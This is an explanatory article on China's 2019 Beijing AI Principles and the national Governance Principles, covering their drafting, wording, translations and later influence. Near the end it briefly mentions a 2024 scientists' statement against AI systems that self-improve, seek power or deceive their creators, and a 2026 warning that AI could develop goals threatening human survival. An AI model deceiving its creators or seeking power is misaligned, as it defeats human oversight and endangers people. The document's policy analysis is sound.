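# China's 2019 AI principles: the Beijing AI Principles and the national Governance Principles

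## How Chinese institutions came to write AI principles in 2019

The Beijing AI Principles and the Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence are two short Chinese statements from 2019 on how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released the fifteen Beijing AI Principles on 25 May. On 17 June, an expert committee set up earlier that year by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the eight Governance Principles, subtitled "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence".

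Neither text is law. BAAI's text is unusual in calling for research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The committee's text has more official weight. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, describes it as the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. The Chinese title of the Beijing AI Principles translates literally as "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence", but they are separate from the Beijing Consensus on AI and education, a UNESCO document that delegates adopted at a conference in the city that same month.

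### Soft law and the rush of principles

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty. Any effect they have comes through reputation and professional habit, or through later lawmakers who borrow the wording. Soft law is appealing for a fast-moving technology because a company or an institute can draft a page of principles in weeks, without a parliament, and revise it when the technology changes, while legislation takes years. China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, told reporters on 8 March 2019 that AI was developing faster than laws, ethics and public governance, as China Daily (2019) reported.

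*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 sets of AI principles, two from 2016, thirteen from 2017 and twelve from 2018. Universities, professional societies and non-profits had written thirteen of them, companies ten, and governments or public bodies four (two from a Japanese ministry, one from Britain's House of Lords and one from a European advisory group). Companies had practical as well as ethical reasons to write principles, since, as MERICS points out, a firm that deals with the risks of its products early may avoid a backlash from regulators or the public.

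Only one of the 27 sets was Chinese, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018, and Zeng had led the work on it. Chinese companies also had positions, but the technology news site TechNode observed in 2019 that representatives of Baidu and Tencent had mostly set them out in Chinese, for a domestic audience, and that few people abroad knew of them.

Doubts about AI principles were already common when the Chinese texts appeared. TechNode quoted an Oxford researcher as saying of such principles, "We've got enough". Nesta, a British innovation foundation, saw a consensus forming around transparency, fairness and privacy, but much less agreement on how to interpret those words or put them into practice.

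### What the State Council asked for in 2017

China's official interest in AI ethics predates most of that pile. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows a document concerned mainly with industry. China was to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. To each of these dates the State Council also attached a target for rules:

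- By 2020, initial ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas".
- By 2025, an initial system of AI laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies, plus the ability to assess and control the security of AI.
- By 2030, a more comprehensive version of the same system.

In a later part of the plan, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal responsibility in AI cases and on the protection of privacy and property. It also wanted a system for tracing decisions and holding someone accountable for them, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and early safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, the applications closest to market. It told officials to promote self-discipline in the industry and to punish data abuse and violations of privacy more heavily. The State Council thus planned to use soft law together with binding law, starting with principles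 and adding statutes by 2025.

The plan had an outward-looking side as well. China would "actively participate in global governance of AI" and deepen cooperation on international rules.

The State Council placed the office for carrying all this out inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, which largely explains why the national principles came from that ministry's experts. The council also ordered the creation of a strategy advisory committee. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists the 27 people the ministry named to it in November 2017. One was Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University who would chair the governance committee two years later.

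At a BAAI conference in October 2019, the vice-minister of science and technology, Li Meng, listed the new committee and its Governance Principles among the steps the ministry had taken to carry out the plan, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). The Beijing AI Principles are connected to the plan more loosely, through BAAI.

### BAAI and the survey of 27 sets

BAAI formally opened in November 2018. The following spring, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the institute brought together Peking University, Tsinghua University and companies including Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Meituan and the facial recognition firm Megvii. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, headed BAAI.

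Most accounts describe BAAI as backed by both the science ministry and the Beijing city government, but the city contributed much more money. Beijing's science and technology commission put in 340 million yuan over 2018 and 2019, and Haidian, a city district that houses many of China's technology firms, helped with office space. A deputy director of the commission said that the city would next seek the ministry's support to take on national AI projects. The ministry's limited role affects how much official approval one can read into the Beijing AI Principles. TechNode thought it "very likely" that the ministry had approved them for publication, which is a reasonable guess. The State Council neither wrote nor endorsed them.

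The head of BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and governance is Zeng Yi (Zeng is the family name), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI. He wrote the December 2018 survey with two colleagues at the academy's Institute of Automation, and it is the closest thing there is to a preparatory study for the 2019 principles. The science ministry's research centre for new-generation AI funded the survey under a project on the social ethics of AI.

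Zeng and colleagues looked for the topics that the 27 sets shared and those they left out. They chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI together with superintelligence. They picked keywords for each topic by hand. Searching for those keywords alone would miss a text that makes the same point in other words, so they expanded the lists using word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word based on the words that tend to appear near it, here in a large collection of news. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are. The researchers ranked candidate words by closeness to each keyword and kept only those ranked above the first word whose meaning had clearly drifted. For "fairness",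 this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". A set counted as covering a topic if it used any word on the expanded list even once.

Most of the sets of principles did not cover the tenth topic, AGI and superintelligence, and this gap is relevant to 2019. IBM had dismissed part of the idea, saying that its "cognitive systems" would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency.

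The method is crude, as its inventors partly concede when they note that "race" can mean an arms race in one text and ethnicity in another. It also counts a passing mention of a topic as much as a full page. The survey compares types of author and found, for example, that governments wrote about accountability significantly less than academics did, but that finding deserves little weight because the sample included only four government texts. The gap on AGI is more reliable because the terms are distinctive and hard to use by accident, though the method could have missed principles that described concerns about very advanced AI in other words.

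Zeng and colleagues closed with three pieces of advice for future writers of AI principles. Companies and academics should take safety more seriously. Writers should plan for AGI and superintelligence over the long term, so that arrangements for handling the risks are already in place. They should also move from "human-centered" design to "harmonious" design, which would consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The last proposal is the strangest to readers of Western AI ethics, where human-centered design is usually the goal.

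Six months later, both Chinese documents referred to harmony between humans and machines, and both ended with the risks of more advanced AI. The survey does not prove that it led to this content. But according to *Yi Zeng*, an interview for the journal *National Science Review* (Jia, 2020), Zeng jointly led the drafting of both texts, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

### The expert committee

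The body behind the Governance Principles has a long name, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, and a short membership list. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the Governance Principles names seven people:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
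- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an online retailer
- Yin Qi, Megvii

Huang, the head of BAAI, and Zeng, the head of its ethics centre, held two of the seven seats on the national committee. Megvii was also linked to both institutions. It was a BAAI member and the first company to set up a joint laboratory with BAAI. A small group of people, several of whom already worked together, was behind both documents, so it is misleading to treat them as independent readings of Chinese opinion, one from scientists and one from the state.

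Two of the committee's seats went to companies, JD.com and Megvii, that sold products the principles were supposed to govern, including Megvii's facial recognition. MERICS takes their presence as evidence that companies directly helped shape official guidance. The investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who was not a member, reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting.

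Sources disagree about when the ministry formed the committee. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019 without a source. New America gives March and attributes the date to Xue Lan, the committee's chair, so March is better supported. The two accounts would be consistent if the decision was made on 15 February, at the annual work conference of the office in charge of the 2017 plan, and the committee formally started in March. This is conjecture, since Murphy's description of the conference doesn't mention a governance committee. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) gives only the year, although Huang was a member of the committee.

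The committee worked fast, whichever date is correct. The science minister said in May that the committee was drafting principles, and it had finished by mid-June.

### Four weeks in May and June

The Chinese texts came out in the middle of an international burst of the same activity.

| Date (2019) | Body | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies | Principles on AI |
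| 25 May | BAAI | Beijing AI Principles |
| 31 May | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (China) | Draft Joint Pledge |
| June | G20, the group of large economies that includes China | AI principles |
| 17 June | Expert committee | Governance Principles |

Several English-language accounts, including New America's and TechNode's, date the Beijing AI Principles to 28 May. Wu and colleagues cite BAAI's web page as last updated that day, which probably explains the discrepancy.

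The draft Joint Pledge came from another state-linked body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A group of institutions founded the alliance in October 2017, led by a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge calls the alliance a "pseudo-official organization" and says it had more than 250 regular members. Its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The alliance invited comments on the draft until 30 June, and it was unclear at the time whether every member would sign a final version.

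The eighteen articles cover much of the same ground as BAAI's principles from a week earlier, with more attention to what a company would have to do. Signatories would make sure that a human can promptly take over an AI system, give extra protection to minors' personal data, carry out ethical reviews, and retrain workers whose jobs AI had replaced. One article recommends new forms of insurance to spread the social risks of the industry. The articles contain little on enforcement beyond a promise to obey existing law and to "accept society's supervision". Signatories would also keep studying the potential risks of AI and stop it from "weakening and replacing humanity's position", but the articles mention neither AGI nor superintelligence. This omission suggests that Chinese institutions in general did not yet share the interest of Zeng's circle in either.

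When the expert committee published its principles on 17 June, its members explained their purpose largely as joining an international discussion. Zeng told Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, that some forty nations and international organisations had already issued guidelines, and that it was "crucial for China to be a part of the conversation". Xue pointed to more immediate problems, including data privacy and deepfakes, the AI-manipulated videos on which the United States Congress had held its first hearing the week before.

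## The Beijing AI Principles and their clause on superintelligence

BAAI's fifteen principles fill little more than a page. Zeng was the lead drafter, according to the official English version, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). In the preamble, the drafters call the principles "an initiative" and link them to building a "community of common destiny", a slogan of Chinese foreign policy.

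| Part | Principle | What the drafters ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good | AI that benefits all humankind and the environment |
| | For Humanity | Respect for human values, privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights |
| | Be Responsible | Researchers and developers who consider the risks of their products and act to reduce them |
| | Control Risks | Continuous work on robustness, reliability and controllability |
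| | Be Ethical | Systems that are as fair as possible and easier to explain, trace and audit |
| | Be Diverse and Inclusive | Benefits for as many people as possible, especially those whom AI tends to neglect |
| | Open and Share | Open platforms, to prevent monopolies over data |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly | Users who know enough to avoid misuse |
| | Informed-consent | Consent from the people a system affects, and ways to revoke data and services |
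| | Education and Training | Help in adapting to AI psychologically, emotionally and technically |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment | Caution about AI that may have a huge impact on jobs |
| | Harmony and Cooperation | Cooperation across fields and borders, to avoid a "malicious AI race" |
| | Adaptation and Moderation | Rules that change with the technology and do not hinder its proper use |
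| | Subdivision and Implementation | More detailed guidelines for particular uses of AI |
| | Long-term Planning | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and "strategic designs" |

Only two of the fifteen principles specify who has to act. Researchers and developers should take "concrete actions" against the risks of their products, and users should understand a system well enough not to misuse it. The other thirteen mostly call for "measures" or "efforts" without specifying who is responsible for them, so an outsider could rarely identify anyone who had failed to comply.

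The drafters also hedge by asking for privacy, dignity and rights to be "sufficiently respected" and, in the same principle, for AI to serve "the overall interests of mankind", without guidance on what to do when the two conflict. TechNode thought the drafters were sincere but found the text hard to take seriously given Chinese practice. One of its examples was an August 2018 paper, with funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, on AI models that could identify people's ethnicity.

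### Revocation, jobs and races

Revocation is the most concrete idea in the part on use. The Beijing AI Principles call for "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" to protect users' rights and interests when "unexpected circumstances" occur, but they don't define revocation. The plainest reading is that users could take back their data, or that a company could withdraw a service that had gone wrong.

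Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on patients' scans and the scans then leak. A patient could presumably demand that the company delete them. It is unclear whether the company would also have to retrain the model without them, which would cost more than deleting them. The provision also applies only in unexpected circumstances, which do not include a patient simply changing their mind.

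On jobs, the drafters recommend an "inclusive attitude" to AI's effects in general and a "cautious attitude" to promoting applications that could have a huge impact on employment. The caution applies only to promotion, so a company could still build such systems. The drafters considered work that AI might take away or change, but not the working conditions of people managed by an algorithm. Zeng (2020) took up that problem a year later in a set of lecture slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*. He criticised food delivery software that penalised riders for being slower than their fastest colleagues and so pushed them to break traffic rules. One of the companies in his example was Meituan, which had helped to form BAAI.

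The Beijing AI Principles do not explain what would make an AI race "malicious". The word leaves room for ordinary competition, which the drafters could hardly have condemned given the State Council's goals for 2030.

### "Optimizing Symbiosis"

The drafters' answer to such a race is cooperation under "the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'", another phrase they leave undefined. At the launch, Zeng spoke of symbiosis among human institutions, hoping for cooperation between organisations, institutions and countries "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis", as quoted in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). But in an essay for Nesta, Danit Gal reports that Zeng explained the phrase as a reference to harmony in Chinese philosophy, where all forms of life evolve together without competing, and applied it especially to humans and machines.

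In his 2020 slides, Zeng traces optimizing symbiosis to Confucian ideas of harmony from about 500 BCE. He extends harmony from the self, the family and government to different races and countries, and finally to humans and AI. He finds similar ideas in the Japanese concept of *wa*, peaceful unity within a group whose members put the community before their personal interests, and in the African philosophy of Ubuntu, "I am because we are". Zeng (2021) adds South Korea and argues that each culture's understanding of harmony enriches the others.

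Governments can pursue harmony between countries, a familiar diplomatic goal, whatever they think AI is, but harmony with AI only makes sense if some future AI could live alongside people as a partner. Zeng believes this may happen, and his 2018 survey had already described future AI as a "cognitive living system". The 2019 text gives little sign of this idea, since the phrase in question appears there in a sentence about institutions coping together with AI's effects. Harmony is also not a safety method, because a superintelligence would need some reason to want it, and the drafters don't suggest one.

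### The long-term clause

The last principle is two sentences long. It encourages ongoing study of the dangers that augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence might pose, and calls for considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature".

The goal is ambitious, but the verbs are so weak that a government that considered a strategic design and then dropped it would have complied. The clause sets no capability threshold above which different rules apply, assigns no duties, names no body to do the research or judge the results, and gives no date. It does not mention human control over AGI or the possibility of not building it. It is also in the part on governance, so it is not clearly addressed to the laboratories that would build such systems.

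Zeng seems to use "augmented intelligence" in a stronger sense than companies, which often use the term for software that helps people do their jobs. That would explain why it appears next to superintelligence. A diagram in his 2020 slides shows machines becoming more like humans and humans becoming more like machines. It places augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence together where the two paths meet, under the label "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings". On this reading, the drafters were also worried about people who merge with machines.

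The clause's wording closely follows the 2018 survey, in which Zeng and colleagues titled their advice on the subject "Long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) and recommended "long-term planning". The Beijing AI Principles also touch on all ten of the survey's topics by its keyword test, which only one of the 27 earlier sets had done. These parallels strongly suggest that Zeng used his survey as a checklist.

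The survey found AGI missing from most earlier sets of AI principles but not all, so Gal's claim that the long-term outlook is unique in the world is too strong. The wording was unusual within China. Three weeks later the national committee, on which Zeng also sat, referred only to "increasingly advanced AI" (DigiChina, *新一代人工智能治理原则*, 2019).

### Who endorsed the principles, and when

BAAI's official text lists the endorsers on the day of release as Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Automation and Computing Technology), and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA). AITISA is a different body from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which wrote the Joint Pledge.

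The official list includes no company. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent are connected to it through AITISA, which Xinhua described at the time as an "AI industrial league" involving firms like those three. Later accounts gave the companies a larger role. TechNode listed them as endorsers, and Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, relaying a report in *Technology Review*, said they helped draft the text. They may well have commented on drafts, since the British foreign ministry's blog, FCDO (2019), describes a consultation that included technology companies. But there is no good evidence that any of the three signed in its own name. The list ends in "etc.", so an unlisted signature is possible, though it would be odd for BAAI to leave out its most famous signatories.

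The official text gives the release date as 25 May. Some other accounts give 28 May, which cannot be right because Xinhua reported the launch on 26 May. The update to BAAI's web page may not be the only source of the confusion, since China Daily also posted Xinhua's story on 28 May, with the correct date still in the text.

### A laboratory about to train a stronger model

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has its chips and data ready and expects its next training run to produce a model far more capable than any it has built. Its managers want to follow the Beijing AI Principles.

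Be Responsible is the most demanding clause for the managers. They would have to think seriously about the risks and take concrete steps to reduce them, so starting the training run without a risk assessment would be a breach. But the managers decide what counts as enough. Under Control Risks, they should keep improving controllability, with no minimum level, so they would comply even if the new model were twice as capable and only slightly easier to control. Be Ethical would favour keeping auditable records, though the Beijing AI Principles name no auditor.

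Several other principles are relevant to the decision but do not settle it. If the managers are rushing because a competitor is about to train a similar model, they are arguably in the kind of race that Harmony and Cooperation warns against, but they have no obligation to tell the competitor or anyone else. Open and Share encourages them to share the model widely, which could be the most dangerous choice if the model is good at cyberattacks, for example. The drafters do not say whether openness or risk control takes priority. The call for caution about jobs would apply later, when the laboratory promoted the finished product.

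The remaining clause, on the long term, is the only one that names the kind of system the laboratory might end up with. The managers could honour it by funding a study of AGI risks, and the training run could go ahead before the study was finished. So the laboratory could follow all fifteen principles and still start the run immediately, without outside review. Under Subdivision and Implementation, the drafters foresaw more detailed guidelines for particular uses of AI, which could have included a threshold for dangerous training runs, but they left that work to others.

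### What BAAI and Zeng did next

Of the later documents, *Artificial Intelligence for Children* draws most clearly on the Beijing AI Principles, though it has nothing to do with superintelligence. MERICS lists this set of nineteen principles in its timeline under September 2020. BAAI and its partners reused the headings "Be responsible" and "Control risks", and they required AI for children to meet higher standards of maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability, four qualities that the 2019 principles list in the same order.

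This later text is more specific. Children and their guardians should be able to refuse consent, erase data and revoke authorisations, and not only in unexpected circumstances. Developers should make clear when a child is dealing with a machine. Xiaomi, Megvii and the security company 360 endorsed these principles under their own names, alongside the industry alliance. BAAI listed companies individually when they signed individually, which is another reason to doubt that Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent signed individually in 2019.

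The link between the long-term clause and BAAI's later work on extreme risks is much looser. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) dates the first signs of concern among China's scientific elite to around 2020 and says the debate accelerated after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In June 2023, BAAI hosted a full-day forum on frontier AI safety, where leading Chinese computer scientists met Western colleagues. The clause encourages this sort of research discussion, but it was four years old by then, and the release of ChatGPT explains the timing better. Prominent people outside BAAI, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao at Tsinghua, were also giving similar warnings that year.

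That October, scientists from China and the West held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park in England. Zeng and the BAAI adviser Zhang Hongjiang signed its statement, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院, the Tsinghua institute whose dean helped convene the dialogue. BAAI then co-hosted the second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The 24 signatories of that dialogue's statement (a count from the newsletter AI Safety in China) included BAAI's leadership and Xue Lan. They called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

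Under these red lines, the managers of the laboratory in the example would have to find out whether the new model could do any of these things and give up the project if it could. The statement is no more binding than the 2019 principles, but it does set limits that a laboratory could cross. FAR.AI, the other host, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the statement on the second day. This is encouraging, but as an organiser, FAR.AI has an interest in the result.

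Zeng's own later statements clearly show this continuity. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that there was a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding some might take decades. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Zeng also signed two international open letters in 2023, one for a pause in giant AI experiments and one on the risk of extinction.

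Zeng also kept using his vocabulary from 2019. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, an undated set of slides, he treats red lines as a passive approach to risk and "Optimizing Symbiosis" as the active one. He argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough, because human values will have to adapt to a society shared with artificial beings.

In February 2025 BAAI became a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) raised questions about the association's domestic mandate, its ties to government and its ability to test models. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) describes a closed workshop on evaluating frontier AI that the association organised in Shanghai in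 July 2026. BAAI's membership is weak evidence of the 2019 clause's influence, because the eight founding institutions included universities and government think tanks that had their own reasons to join.

By 2026 Zeng and BAAI had rather different emphases. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argued that the usual method of training AI on human feedback would probably fail for superintelligence, and that it was "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety. In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that nobody could ever build a mathematically safe AI, and that people should therefore never let AI make their decisions. 华侨网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), which reported the remarks, lists his posts as Renmin University and a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, not BAAI. He also said AI should assist people as a tool,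 which is hard to reconcile with the "partner" described in his slides unless he was speaking only of present systems.

BAAI is itself a laboratory that trains models. In a press release for its June conference, Barchart's *Unprecedented global momentum* (2026), it reported that it had released more than 200 open-source models, with over a billion downloads. Of the fifteen principles, this best fits Open and Share. The conference programme included AI safety and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. By BAAI's account, the panel on self-improvement agreed that self-evolving AI might become a catalyst for further advances. Two years earlier, BAAI's leaders had signed a statement opposing autonomous self-improvement, among other things.

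Warnings like Zeng's have since appeared in the Communist Party's press. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down.

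## The national Governance Principles and the later rules that draw on them

While BAAI was preparing its fifteen principles, the expert committee was writing the national ones. The committee said in its announcement that this was its main task for 2019, and that it had issued an online call for suggestions, held repeated discussions among experts, and consulted various parties. Zhang Xu, of the science ministry's planning department, said the process had produced a consensus, according to Technology Times. Neither account gives the number of suggestions or mentions a change that resulted from one, so it is hard to tell how much influence outsiders had.

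The Governance Principles are not binding, because the committee is an advisory body that cannot make law. The text contains no penalties and names no regulator. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI policies, misleadingly labels the document as "enacted" by the central government, but also calls the principles "aspirational". They were still the most official Chinese statement on AI ethics at the time, because the office in charge of the State Council's 2017 plan had set up the committee. A state television report by Liu went further and called them "the basis for future legislation".

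| Principle | What the committee asks for |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI that serves the common well-being of humanity, fits human values and promotes harmony between humans and machines |
| Fairness and justice | Equal opportunity, and no bias in data, algorithms or products |
| Inclusion and sharing | Green development, smaller gaps between regions, help for disadvantaged groups, and no monopolies over data or platforms |
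| Respect for privacy | Limits at every stage of handling personal data, and a way to revoke permission |
| Safety and controllability | Systems that people can increasingly understand, audit and control |
| Shared responsibility | Self-discipline, obedience to the law, and clear accountability |
| Open collaboration | Cooperation across disciplines and borders, leading to international rules |
| Agile governance | Prompt action on risks, better management, and research on more advanced AI |

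Much of this overlaps with the Beijing AI Principles, but those limit revoking permission to use data to "unexpected circumstances". The committee sets no such limit, so the patient in the earlier example could withdraw their scans just because they changed their mind. The committee does not mention AI's effects on employment or a "malicious AI race", both of which worried BAAI's drafters. It also wants international rules to respect each country's own approach to governing AI, which a government could cite when it rejects criticism from abroad.

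### Safe and controllable

Under the fifth principle, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. The committee also calls for robustness, resistance to interference, and the capacity to assess and manage safety. It asks for all these improvements "gradually" and sets no minimum standard for systems to meet before release.

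The Chinese word for "safe" here, *anquan*, means both safety and security. A self-driving car is safe if it does not hit pedestrians and secure if hackers cannot take over the steering. Chinese officials can use *anquan* for either, and also for keeping politically sensitive content offline. Sheehan notes that Party leaders had for years called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, in contexts that suggested national security and sovereign control, not technical safety. The committee uses the same phrase in its preamble.

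The term "controllable" is also unclear. In DigiChina's *Forum* on a July 2026 speech by President Xi Jinping, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes that control may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

The technical reading of *anquan* fits the fifth principle best, because engineers can work on robustness, explainability and traceability. But the word can serve a different purpose in binding rules. In the year after September 2021, China issued its first regulations specifically on AI, covering recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They required companies to complete *anquan* evaluations, and Sheehan says the goal was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic or social rights.

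### Shared responsibility and agile governance

The sixth principle calls for an accountability mechanism that makes clear what developers, users and *shouyongzhe*, which New America translates as "beneficiaries", are each responsible for. It also says the people affected should be told about the risks. The committee does not say how to divide the blame between the developer and the hospital if, for example, diagnostic software misses a tumour. The beneficiaries could include the patient, and it is unclear what a patient would be responsible for.

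The committee does not define agile governance either. The term usually means that regulators adjust rules often as a technology changes, without waiting for a complete statute. The committee says regulators should respect the way AI naturally develops, encourage innovation and order, and find and resolve risks promptly. This approach suits a technology that changes every few months, but it works less well for irreversible harm, because regulators may discover the risk only after the damage. The committee also sets no conditions under which a developer should stop and wait.

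### The Chinese original and the English versions

China Daily's government website published an official English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on the same day. It departs from the Chinese in several places where DigiChina's unofficial translation, published by New America, is closer.

| Subject | Chinese original, translated literally | Official English | DigiChina |
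|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development | Economic, social and ecological | Adds the UN development goals | No mention of the UN |
| Competition | Open and orderly | "open and fair" | "open and orderly" |
| Theft and leaking of personal data | Oppose | "strictly prohibited" | "combat" |
| Safety of AI systems | Pay close attention to it | "should be ensured" | "Pay close attention" |
| Goal of international cooperation | A framework, standards and norms | A framework | A framework, standards and norms |
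| Governance system | Improve it | Adds "muti-stakeholders" (sic) | "perfect" it |
| Whom future AI should benefit | Humanity | "human society" | "society" |

"Multi-stakeholder" governance usually means that companies and civil society make rules alongside governments. The Chinese sentence does not include this idea, but the seventh principle does call for coordination among governments, companies, social organisations and the public. The official English therefore exaggerates the role of companies and civil society, though the principles do give them one.

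The change from "orderly" to "fair" competition is harder to justify. Competition is orderly when the authorities keep it within bounds, which need not make it fair to every competitor.

Most of these changes bring the text closer to the language of international organisations, and the committee's members had said they wanted China to join an international discussion. So the changes were probably deliberate, though some may be slips. The official English version also refers to "juggling" personal information where the Chinese means tampering with it.

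For the final words, the Chinese original, in a copy from Sun Yat-sen University, has *renlei*, "humanity", which neither English version translates exactly. The difference matters mainly to anyone looking for a concern with extreme risks, because "humanity" more plainly includes the survival of the species.

### The higher-level AI clause

Those words end the clause on higher-level AI. In it, the committee calls for continuously researching and anticipating the potential risks of more advanced future AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity.

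In its long-term clause, BAAI also called for continuous research on risks. The committee kept that request but dropped the terms AGI, superintelligence and augmented intelligence, along with the "strategic designs". It added anticipation, which Zeng described to Liu as "strategic research to predict the future". It also moved the subject from its own principle to the last sentence of the principle on agile governance. BAAI wanted AI to benefit "society and nature", but the committee's clause mentions only humanity.

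The vaguer wording has the advantage of covering every new generation of AI, since a company that denies it is building AGI can hardly deny that its next model will be more advanced than its last. Because the clause is so broad, it doesn't indicate which advances deserve the most concern.

The committee did not explain why it left out the stronger terms. It knew of them, since Zeng, a member, had just used them in BAAI's text. The national text had to satisfy more people, including some who were less worried about AI. Li Renhan, another member, told Zhang that AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think".

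### The 2021 Ethical Norms and Sheehan's date

The same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence on 25 September 2021, stating that they refine and implement the Governance Principles. Like the Principles, the norms are soft law, but they are much more detailed, with six basic norms and eighteen specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Managing AI includes making policy, and one article forbids officials from misusing their power over AI in ways that harm people's lawful rights. Under another, suppliers should prepare for emergencies and be ready to help others intervene in a system.

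The most important addition is a passage on control, under which people should be free to refuse an AI service, end an interaction with AI at any time and halt a system's operation, to ensure "that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls the document the first hint that specific concerns about the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, were entering Chinese policy discussions.

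The 2019 clause may well be an earlier hint, but Sheehan's article does not discuss it. It came from the same committee, had the same legal status and explicitly concerned the risks of more advanced AI. In Sheehan's favour, the clause does not specify a particular risk, whereas keeping AI under human control is a central problem in AI safety research.

But the freedoms in the 2021 passage to refuse a service and end an interaction are largely consumer protections that would make sense for a customer service chatbot. The Ethical Norms also do not repeat the reference to more advanced AI. The closest article calls for assessing the potential risks of AI development in general.

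On this evidence, officials first showed interest in the risks of more advanced AI in 2019, and this committee first called for keeping AI under human control in 2021. Neither document shows that the Party's leaders were worried, as Sheehan himself points out about the 2021 one.

### Phrases that returned in 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023, is a diplomatic proposal to other countries and has no legal force. It cites neither earlier document but repeats several phrases from 2019 almost word for word. The repetition is easy to miss in English because the official translators rendered the same Chinese differently each time.

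| Shared Chinese wording | 2019, official English | 2023, official English |
|---|---|---|
| 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 | "more traceable, trustworthy, and easier to audit and monitor" | "trustworthy AI technologies that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced" |
| 窃取、篡改、泄露和其他非法收集利用个人信息 | "Stealing, juggling, leaking and other forms of illegal collection and use" | "theft, tampering, leaking, and other illegal collection and use" |
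| 始终朝着有利于人类…的方向发展 | "always be beneficial for human society" | "always develops in a way that is beneficial to human civilization" |

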